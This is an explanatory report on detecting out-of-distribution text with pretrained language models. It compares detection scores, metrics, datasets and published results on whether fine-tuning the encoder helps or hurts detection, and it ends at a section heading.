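# Out-of-distribution detection with pretrained language models: how fine-tuning changes the features that detectors use

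## How a pretrained encoder is turned into a detector of unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters for text classifiers because they sort texts into a fixed set of classes, usually with no class for "none of these". A classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative will still choose one of those labels for a cake recipe, often with high probability. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the recipe, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the text to a person.

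In-distribution (ID) data are texts from the same source and classes as the labelled examples for the task. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or class. Both terms are defined relative to the labelled examples, not the much larger body of text used for pretraining, so a Wikipedia article is OOD for a classifier of film reviews even if the model was pretrained on Wikipedia.

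Most text classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained encoder, a network that has already learned from unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains the encoder further on labelled examples. The classifier uses the network's internal vectors to assign labels, and a detector can use the same vectors to flag unfamiliar text. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning makes these vectors better or worse for detection.

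### Pretraining on masked words

An encoder turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Later encoders followed the design of Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained by hiding words and having the network guess them. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. In the smaller version of BERT, each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers then revise each vector using all the others, to the left and to the right.

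The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. Suppose it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". The program replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The network gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the training step adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of "hairy". The program doesn't always use the mask symbol because that symbol never appears in ordinary use. Since nothing marks which visible words are genuine, the network also has to keep a useful vector for every token, not only the masked ones.

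Pretraining needs no human labels, because the correct answers are the words hidden from the model. BERT could therefore learn from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Guessing the hidden words well depends on grammar, topic and style, so the encoder's vectors probably contain some information about each.

Many of the detection experiments use RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's masked-word objective but used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trained with larger batches, and chose new words to mask each time a text was repeated. They also dropped BERT's other training task, judging whether two passages were consecutive in the same document.

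### One vector per text, and a head on top

These networks produce one vector per token, but a classifier or detector needs one per text. BERT's designers put a special symbol in front of every input and used the last-layer vector at that position to represent the whole text. The main alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. Devlin and colleagues note that before fine-tuning, the first-position vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, since only the passage-matching task has trained it. RoBERTa is pretrained without even that task. Detection researchers often use the first-position vector without fine-tuning anyway. They call the vector that represents a text its features, however they compute it.

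Fine-tuning begins by adding a classification head, a single layer with one row of weights per class. Multiplying the text's vector by a class's row gives that class's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.94 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.06, and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.3.

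With two classes and vectors of 768 numbers, the head has 1,536 weights. The other 110 million or so parameters of the smaller BERT come from pretraining, but fine-tuning updates all of them together with the head. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues report that each of their results can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning.

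Fine-tuning produces a second encoder, which gives the same text a different vector. The vector from the original encoder is called the text's pretrained features, and the vector from the new one is called its fine-tuned features. An engineer can also leave the encoder frozen and train only a small model on top of it. When Devlin and colleagues did this for finding names in news text, using the top four layers, they scored 96.1 on the F1 measure of accuracy, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning. So the pretrained features already contain a good deal of information that a task can use.

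### A score, a threshold and two ways to grade them

A detector gives each text *x* a score *S*(*x*) and compares it with a threshold. Papers differ on whether a higher score means a more familiar or a less familiar text. In this report, a higher score always means a less familiar text, and the detector flags texts that score above the threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold using only ID texts, so that 95% of them score below it. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect in advance every kind of text that might arrive.

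The oldest score in regular use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Write *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) for the logit of class *c*. Then

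$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},\qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c(x).$$

If a text has logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The highest probability is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94, so the unfamiliarity score is about 0.06.

A top probability of 0.94 does not mean the text has a 94% chance of belonging to the class. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They argued that ranking inputs by this probability can still be informative, because OOD inputs tend to get somewhat lower values than correctly classified ID inputs, so a detector is graded on how well it ranks inputs.

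Most evaluations of detectors use two measures. Suppose a detector scores twenty ID texts and four OOD texts. Eighteen of the ID texts score 0.10 or less, and the other two score 0.30 and 0.50. The OOD texts score 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. With 20 ID texts and 4 OOD texts, there are 80 pairs to compare. The OOD text at 0.20 scores higher than 18 ID texts, the one at 0.40 scores higher than 19, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD text therefore scores higher in 77 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

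FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts. Here that means accepting nineteen of the twenty ID texts, so the detector accepts every text with a score up to 0.30. One of the four OOD texts scores 0.20 and is accepted, so FPR95 is 25%. It is useful to look at both figures because a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can still accept a quarter of the OOD texts.

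Some authors reverse FPR95 by setting the threshold to catch 95% of OOD texts and counting false alarms among the ID texts. In the example, the detector would have to flag every text scoring 0.20 or higher to catch all four OOD texts. Two of the twenty ID texts would then be false alarms, giving a rate of 10% instead of 25%. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports both versions, and the gap can be large on real data. One of the paper's older, non-transformer models scores 27.8% by the definition used here and 16.4% by the reverse.

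Neither measure depends on how common OOD texts are. If one text in a hundred is OOD, a detector set to accept 95% of ID texts raises about five false alarms for every OOD text, even if it misses none of the OOD texts.

MSP was a reasonable starting point by these measures. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 90% on the random noise. With simple word-vector classifiers, they got 95% for telling product reviews from film reviews, but only 75% when they trained on fifteen discussion-group topics and tried to detect five others from the same collection.

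### Energy and distance

MSP discards some information. Add the same constant to every logit and the probabilities do not move: logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same 0.94 as 4, 1 and 0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}.$$

The temperature *T* is usually 1. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 then have an energy of −log 58.3, or about −4.07. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 have a higher energy, about −1.07, so the input that produced them is treated as less familiar. In an image classification example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar and an unfamiliar picture get top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

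At *T* = 1, the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two effects partly cancel in MSP. However, cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the loss itself does not fix the level of the logits, which energy measures. Only experiments can show whether familiar inputs get larger logits. On images, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%, although AUROC barely moved (90.9% to 91.9%). On text, the gain has been small. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested both scores with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight pairs of ID and OOD data and got an average FPR95 of 71.6% for energy and 72.9% for MSP.

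Distance scores ignore the head and work on the feature vector *z*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis version, which measures how far *z* lies from the nearest class mean. It needs the mean of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share. With *N* labelled examples, *N*<sub>c</sub> of them in class *c*:

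$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top,$$

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

The matrix Σ measures how much the ID data vary around their own class means. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the covariance of the whole dataset would also include the gaps between the classes. The score uses the inverse of Σ, so a departure from the mean counts for more in directions where ID texts vary little. Suppose the features have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text 2 units from the mean along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

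Lee and colleagues justified the formula by assuming that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the shared covariance. Under that assumption the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax classifier's. The resemblance does not prove that real features are Gaussian, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on an image model's features and found that they were not. Their own score drops the assumption. It scales every vector to length one and takes the distance from the new text to its *k*-th closest ID training example:

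$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad \hat z=z/\lVert z\rVert_2.$$

*k* is a tunable setting; Sun and colleagues used 50 for a ten-class image dataset and 200 for a hundred-class one. On the ten-class dataset, with the same trained network, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. These averages cover five OOD sets; Mahalanobis distance did much better on two of them and much worse on two others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on text, the average results for the two distances were within about four points of each other.

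For the dispute over fine-tuning, the most important difference between the scores is what they require. MSP and energy are computed from logits, so they need a trained head. The distances are computed from feature vectors and need no head, so a researcher can compare their results on pretrained and fine-tuned features. Mahalanobis distance uses labels to compute the class means, but this does not require changing the encoder's weights. Nearest-neighbour distance does not use labels.

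Anyone who copies a formula from this literature should check its sign. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) accepts a text as ID when its score is high, but prints the Mahalanobis score without the minus sign that this rule needs. The energy formula in Chen and colleagues lacks both the minus sign and the logarithm. This is presumably a misprint, because their energy results track MSP so closely. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the correct energy formula but says that OOD inputs have lower energy, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found.

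### Kinds of unfamiliar text

Texts can be unfamiliar in different ways, and the scores respond more strongly to some than to others. In 2021, Udit Arora, William Huang and He He proposed separating changes of meaning from changes of background, and later papers have mostly used this distinction.

In a semantic shift, the OOD text comes from the same source as the ID data but belongs to a class absent from training. For example, an assistant that has learned to handle requests like "Move fifty dollars to my savings" might receive "Can I appeal a parking ticket?"

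In a background shift, also called a non-semantic shift, the classes stay the same but the source, style or length of the text changes. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on review excerpts such as "A tender, beautifully acted drama" might receive "My sister and I finally watched this last weekend, and although the first half hour drags I ended up loving it."

In a cross-task shift, the two texts come from datasets made for different purposes, so they differ in both class and source. For example, the same sentiment classifier might receive "The committee will vote on the budget on Thursday."

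The term "semantic shift" has different meanings in different papers. Chen and colleagues use it as defined here, for unseen classes from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues call that "same-domain shift" and use "semantic shift" for pairs of different datasets, such as discussion-group posts and film reviews, which are cross-task shifts as defined above. Two papers can therefore report opposite results for "semantic shift" without contradicting each other. Many authors also call inputs near-OOD if they come from the same domain as the ID data, and far-OOD if they come from a different one.

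Six datasets recur in the experiments. The lengths below, in tokens, and most of the counts come from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | What it holds | Average length | Typical OOD partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Requests to a dialogue assistant, 150 intents | 8 | 1,000 requests that fit none of the intents |
| ROSTD | Requests to a dialogue assistant, 12 intents | 7 | 3,090 utterances, mainly subjective, vague or over-emotional |
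| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to discussion groups on 20 subjects, from motorcycles to space | 289 | Datasets made for other tasks |
| News Category | News items by topic; Chen and colleagues keep 5 topics as ID | 30 | The remaining topics |
| SST-2 | Snippets of film reviews, positive or negative | 19 | IMDB, or datasets made for other tasks |
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews, positive or negative | 230 | SST-2 |

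SST-2 and IMDB are the standard pair for background shift, and an IMDB review is on average twelve times as long as an SST-2 snippet. A detector that only counted words would tell most of the reviews from the snippets. Papers also disagree about who wrote the texts. Hendrycks and others attribute the SST-2 snippets to professional critics and the IMDB reviews to amateurs, while Chen and colleagues say the reverse.

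The best way to form the vector also depends on the kind of shift. Chen and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to a RoBERTa model that had not been fine-tuned and varied only how they reduced each text to one vector. With the first-position vector, FPR95 was 29.9% for background shifts and 70.7% for semantic shifts. When they averaged the token vectors from the first and last layers instead, FPR95 rose to 36.0% for background shifts and fell to 47.5% for semantic shifts. Comparing pretrained and fine-tuned features using only the first-position vector will therefore understate how well pretrained features can detect unseen classes.

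### The 2020 comparison with earlier models

Researchers asked whether pretrained encoders were good at detection before they debated fine-tuning. To test this, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained eleven sentiment classifiers on SST-2. Seven used older designs: word counts, averages of ready-made word vectors (word2vec and GloVe), and two kinds of neural network that read such vectors, LSTMs and ConvNets. The other four were fine-tuned transformers, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa. The OOD texts came from five unrelated datasets: 20 Newsgroups, image captions, news sentences from a translation corpus, and two collections of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. All the classifiers used MSP as the detection score.

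The table gives averages over the five datasets. The false-alarm column uses the reversed definition, the share of ID texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts.

| Classifier | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 54.2 | 88.4 |
| Averaged word2vec | 51.8 | 86.2 |
| Averaged GloVe | 64.5 | 76.9 |
| LSTM on word2vec | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| LSTM on GloVe | 60.4 | 85.4 |
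| ConvNet on word2vec | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| ConvNet on GloVe | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 83.1 | 42.5 |
| BERT, base | 88.1 | 33.0 |
| BERT, large | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa, large | 88.7 | 43.0 |

Several of the older models did little better than guessing, and on 20 Newsgroups some did far worse. There the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles and space than about the film reviews it was trained on. Every transformer beat every older model on both averages. Size made little difference among the BERT models, and compression lowered AUROC by about five points. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC but more false alarms than either full-sized BERT, largely because of the image captions and the translation corpus.

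Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the quantity of pretraining text could not fully explain BERT's advantage, since the GloVe vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. They thought the diversity of the pretraining data and the self-supervised objective might each contribute. They also stressed that detection still needed much improvement, because RoBERTa's confidence on the translation corpus overlapped heavily with its confidence on film reviews.

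The gap between the old and new models is large enough that most objections to the method would not erase it. But all five tests were cross-task shifts, in which class and source change together, so the study could not show how the same classifiers would perform when only one of them changed. And because MSP needs a trained head, every transformer in the comparison had already been fine-tuned. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning, and do not show what the encoders could have detected without fine-tuning.

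## The case for fine-tuning on labels before measuring distance

Fine-tuning on labels moves texts of the same class closer together in an encoder's feature space and moves the classes apart, which may leave unfamiliar texts far from every class. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues argued that this is why an encoder should be fine-tuned before a detector measures distance in its feature space. Their evidence comes from requests to dialogue assistants.

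### Results on three intent datasets

Podolskiy and colleagues used CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. SNIPS has seven intents and no OOD requests, so they split its intents at random, trained on about three quarters of the data and treated the remaining intents as OOD. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in several sizes and compared them with word counts and with an LSTM and a ConvNet that took GloVe vectors as input.

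They also tested the likelihood ratio, until then the best method for dialogue data. It uses two language models, one trained on the ID requests and the other on the same requests with random noise added. A request counts as unfamiliar if the first model gives it a probability not much higher than the second does.

The table shows AUROC followed by FPR95, both in per cent and averaged over ten runs.

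| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MSP | 91.5 / 43.9 | 94.2 / 25.8 | 92.4 / 41.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 / 39.9 | 97.7 / 9.3 | 83.5 / 58.1 |
| ConvNet, MSP | 94.1 / 24.4 | 95.2 / 32.5 | 93.7 / 20.2 |
| ConvNet, Mahalanobis | 95.2 / 27.8 | 98.1 / 7.8 | 87.1 / 37.8 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 / 12.5 | 99.3 / 1.8 | 95.3 / 18.2 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 / 7.3 | 99.8 / 1.0 | 97.6 / 11.2 |

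RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance ranks first on every dataset. On CLINC150 it leads MSP by only 1.3 points of AUROC, but it accepts 7.3% of the OOD requests, while MSP accepts 12.5%. The SNIPS result is less certain because it depends heavily on which intents are held out. Its FPR95 of 11.2% has a standard deviation of 10.5 points.

Training on labels did not help every network this way. With the ConvNet, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance lowered AUROC on SNIPS from 93.7% to 87.1%. The useful arrangement of features seems to require a pretrained transformer as well as labels.

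The researchers had fine-tuned every transformer in the table, as in the 2020 comparison. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of fine-tuning directly by applying Mahalanobis distance to BERT on CLINC150 before and after fine-tuning. AUROC rose from 75.5% to 97.9%. MSP on the fine-tuned model gave 97.0%.

Podolskiy and colleagues also tried distilled models, which are smaller networks trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation made MSP worse at detection but left Mahalanobis distance about as good as before. This matters for assistants on phones and other small devices, which need smaller models. Among the full models, larger ones did better on CLINC150 and slightly better on ROSTD. RoBERTa also did better than BERT. The researchers attributed this to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data but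 did not test that explanation separately.

### The shape of the fine-tuned features

To explain the results, Podolskiy and colleagues measured the angles and lengths of the feature vectors. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the cosine between two class means averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the 150 class means were nearly perpendicular to one another. Their lengths were also nearly equal, at 19.75 ± 0.23. The cosine between a request's feature vector and its class mean averaged 0.96.

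As a rough estimate, two perpendicular vectors of length 19.75 have endpoints about 28 apart, while a request of the same length with a cosine of 0.96 to its class mean lies about 5.6 from that mean. The classes are therefore compact groups with wide gaps between them.

The ConvNet also kept requests close to their class means, with an average cosine of 0.92. But its class means were less separated, with an average cosine of 0.35 between them, and varied more in length (23.07 ± 1.38).

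150 class means can span at most 150 dimensions, while the feature vectors have at least 768. If ID requests lie close to their class means, they barely vary in most directions. Fine-tuning has pulled ID requests into this small part of the space, but no training step has done the same for requests outside the known classes, so those may deviate in directions where ID requests rarely do.

### Why small deviations can produce a large distance

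Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to exactly this kind of deviation, which is easiest to see after rewriting the formula. A covariance matrix Σ has *d* perpendicular directions *u*<sub>i</sub>, called principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. Write λ<sub>i</sub> for the variance along direction *u*<sub>i</sub>. If none of the variances is zero, the matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

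Let *a*<sub>i</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>(*z* − μ<sub>c</sub>) be the text's deviation from the class mean along direction *i*. Substituting the inverse into the distance gives

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each direction adds its squared deviation divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 1 where the variance is 4 adds 1/4 = 0.25. A deviation of 0.5 where the variance is 0.01 adds 0.25/0.01 = 25. The smaller deviation adds a hundred times as much because it equals five standard deviations, while the larger one equals only half of one.

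The squared Euclidean distance for the same two deviations would instead be 1 + 0.25, so the smaller deviation would supply only a fifth of the total. In experiments by Podolskiy and colleagues, Euclidean distance did far worse than every form of Mahalanobis distance.

They also plotted each term of the sum for every CLINC150 test request, ordered from the highest-variance direction to the lowest. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the ID and OOD requests differed clearly after about the 150th term, which matches the number of classes. The ConvNet and RoBERTa before fine-tuning showed no such pattern.

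### Leaving out the labels or some of the directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) introduced two common variants of the method in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*. The marginal distance ignores the classes and measures from the mean of all the ID data, using the covariance around that mean. The partial distance adds up only some of the terms, such as those for directions with little variance. On text, Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between the variants when training data were plentiful.

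The marginal distance works even though the overall mean can lie far from every class, because its covariance includes the gaps between the classes. The directions that separate the classes therefore have large variances, and a deviation along them adds little to the distance. Computing the marginal distance requires no labels, although the encoder has already learned from them.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested which feature directions matter for classification in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The network's features had 512 dimensions. A new classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as one using all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 reached 20.5%.

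When the OOD images were photographs of house numbers, the 503 low-variance directions detected them with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the first nine directions and 93.9% for all 512. So the directions that were nearly useless for classification were the most useful for detection, at least for images this different from the training data.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite with more similar images. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets differed along the 120 directions with the most variance but were similar along the rest. The remaining directions still added to the total distance and obscured the difference, so the AUROC was about 75%. The geometric explanation therefore fits OOD inputs better when they fall outside the region occupied by the ID data than when they fall inside it.

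Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the marginal distance from the distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Here μ<sub>0</sub> and Σ<sub>0</sub> are the mean and covariance of all the ID data, regardless of class. A direction that does not distinguish the classes contributes about the same amount to both distances, so its contribution largely cancels. This raised AUROC on the CIFAR test to 81%.

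Fine-tuning also helps less on CLINC150 when the detector uses the relative distance. It raised BERT's AUROC from 75.5% to 97.9% with the ordinary distance, but only from 92.0% to 97.6% with the relative one. Much of the information needed for detection was already in the pretrained features, but the ordinary distance mixed it with irrelevant variation. Ren and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes much of that variation, which would explain why the relative distance no longer helped afterwards.

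A six-point gain is still substantial at this level because it cuts the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 8% to about 2.4%.

### How many labelled examples the distance needs

When Podolskiy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of CLINC150, the performance of Mahalanobis distance and its variants dropped less than that of MSP, and marginal distance dropped the least. But the full dataset has 100 examples per intent, and an engineer starting a new assistant may have only a few.

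Talur, Smirnov and Missault tested that case in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2023). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of ROSTD's twelve intents, or 60 requests in all. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 85.0% and accepted 75% of the OOD requests at the usual threshold. When they kept the same encoder but estimated the covariance from the full training set of about 30,000 requests, AUROC rose to 98.9% and the share of OOD requests accepted fell to 5%.

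The 60 labelled requests were enough to produce useful features but too few to estimate the covariance. A covariance matrix computed from 60 points can have non-zero variance in at most 59 directions, and these features have 768 dimensions, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives no weight to the directions with zero variance, so a request can deviate along any of them without raising its score.

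Shrinkage avoids this by mixing the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix *I*:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}}=(1-\alpha)\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, so the second term adds the same fraction of the average variance to every direction. Talur and colleagues set α to 0.1. In their main comparison, with five examples per intent and twenty repetitions, shrinkage raised AUROC on ROSTD from 85.1% to 94.4%. However, energy reached 93.9% and MSP 92.1%, and neither requires estimating a covariance. On CLINC150, where five examples per intent make 750 in total, distance without shrinkage scored 94.3%, distance with shrinkage 94.8% and energy 95.0%. With so few examples, distance loses most of its advantage over scores based on the classifier's logits.

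### Fine-tuned transformers on near-OOD images

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) made a broader case for fine-tuning in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They studied images and DNA sequences rather than text, and focused on near-OOD inputs because existing methods already did well on the easier far-OOD tests.

Their main test again used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The best earlier method had an AUROC of 85%. Vision transformers pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached about 96% with Mahalanobis distance and 92% with MSP. For comparison, the researchers sorted some of the images themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

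Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 67% to 94%.

Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features, using the ID images and some labelled examples from each OOD class. With one example per OOD class, AUROC was 88.7% on the pretrained features and 98.7% on the fine-tuned ones. Even with a hundred examples per class, the pretrained features reached only 97.7%.

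These results show that fine-tuning can help with closely related classes, but the figures may not carry over to text, because the vision transformers were pretrained on labelled images, whereas BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained without human labels. A vision transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8% after fine-tuning. One pretrained with labels, and stopped early so that its classification accuracy was about the same, reached 93.1%.

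### Intent detection in 2025 and 2026

Some recent intent detection systems fine-tune the encoder, while others keep it frozen. Researchers usually hide some of a dataset's intents during training, then test whether the system recognises them as unknown. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged requests that are unknown with the share of unknown requests that the system flags. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common unknown requests are.

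Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, continued the approach of fine-tuning first. They fine-tuned BERT with a loss that pulls requests of the same intent together and pushes different intents apart. They then learned a boundary around each class mean *c*<sub>k</sub>, accepting a request if

$$\lVert A_k(z-c_k)\rVert_2\le\Delta_k.$$

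The square of the left side is a Mahalanobis distance with Σ<sup>−1</sup> replaced by a learned matrix *A*<sub>k</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sub>k</sub> for each class. On CLINC150, the method's average F1 over the known intents and the unknown class was 84.5% with a quarter of the intents known and 90.2% with three quarters known. An earlier method with spherical boundaries scored 79.2% and 88.8% in the same settings.

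Zou and colleagues also tried Llama 3, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, in place of BERT. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests covering 77 intents, F1 was 24.8% with Llama's original features, 73.8% with its fine-tuned features, and 77.8% with BERT.

Two other groups obtained high scores without training their detection encoders on labels. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) combined two sentence encoders and froze both before label training. They trained only a small network on top, with about 1.5 million parameters, using in-distribution requests and artificial outliers. The outliers were either mixtures of feature vectors from different intents or questions from an unrelated dataset.

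In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) used MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, without training it further. They divided each intent's requests into two clusters and drew a boundary around each cluster, using a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between dimensions. Separate fine-tuned models then sorted the accepted requests into intents.

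The table compares both systems with DA-ADB, a 2023 method that fine-tunes BERT and learns spherical boundaries. Each figure is an F1 score in per cent, averaged over tests in which 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents were known.

| System | CLINC150, known intents | CLINC150, unknown | Banking77, known intents | Banking77, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-ADB | 84.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Rashwan and colleagues | 93.7 | 95.9 | 87.4 | 94.1 |
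| Xu and colleagues | 72.7 | 91.4 | 73.7 | 89.6 |

The scores for unknown requests may be weaker evidence against the need for fine-tuning than they appear. When Rashwan and colleagues kept a quarter of the CLINC150 intents, 80% of their test requests were unknown, so a system that flagged every request as unknown would have had an F1 of 89% for the unknown class.

The baselines are also doubtful. Most of the scores for older methods are identical to two decimal places in the two papers, although the researchers describe different test sets, so at least one group probably copied the scores from earlier work. Both groups also used examples of unknown requests to tune their detectors, while Podolskiy and colleagues deliberately avoided using such examples to train theirs.

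Rashwan and colleagues trained the second of their two encoders to reconstruct damaged requests from unlabelled dialogue data before freezing it. In a test on Banking77 with a quarter of the intents known, this encoder gave an F1 of 90.8% for known intents and 95.6% for unknown ones, compared with 65.6% and 89.8% without the dialogue training. Adapting an encoder to the right kind of text can therefore help a great deal, even without labels.

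### Similar intents and overfitting

Podolskiy and colleagues considered similar intents the greatest remaining difficulty. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and their detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some other errors came from mislabelled requests in the dataset. On SNIPS, results dropped sharply when one of two related intents was known and the other was OOD, such as searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. Classifying the remaining intents hardly required the encoder to learn the difference.

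Their three datasets also say little about background shift, where Chen and colleagues later found that fine-tuned features do badly.

They also acknowledged that overfitting could spoil the geometry on which the distance depends. Ren and colleagues observed something like this on DNA sequences, where the task was to detect bacteria from classes absent from training. As they trained a ConvNet from scratch, its test accuracy on known bacteria rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, close to chance.

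The AUROC of a BERT model pretrained on DNA also peaked early in fine-tuning, at 77.5%, and fell to 55.9% by the end. Fort and colleagues report the same 77.5% for DNA, but they used known outliers to choose which version of the model to test. Without such outliers, an engineer would normally choose the version with the highest classification accuracy, which for the ConvNet was a later version that was much worse at detecting outliers. Relative Mahalanobis distance was more stable and gave the final BERT model an AUROC of 72.0%.

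## The case for leaving the pretrained model unchanged

The case for fine-tuning rests mainly on requests to dialogue assistants, where OOD requests look much like ID ones. Uppaal and colleagues argued in 2023 that when the OOD texts come from a different dataset, RoBERTa can detect them better before fine-tuning than after it. They called the approach zero-shot detection because it doesn't update the model's weights on ID or OOD texts. It uses the ID texts only to compute the means and covariance for Mahalanobis distance, or as the neighbours for nearest-neighbour distance.

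### Texts from other datasets

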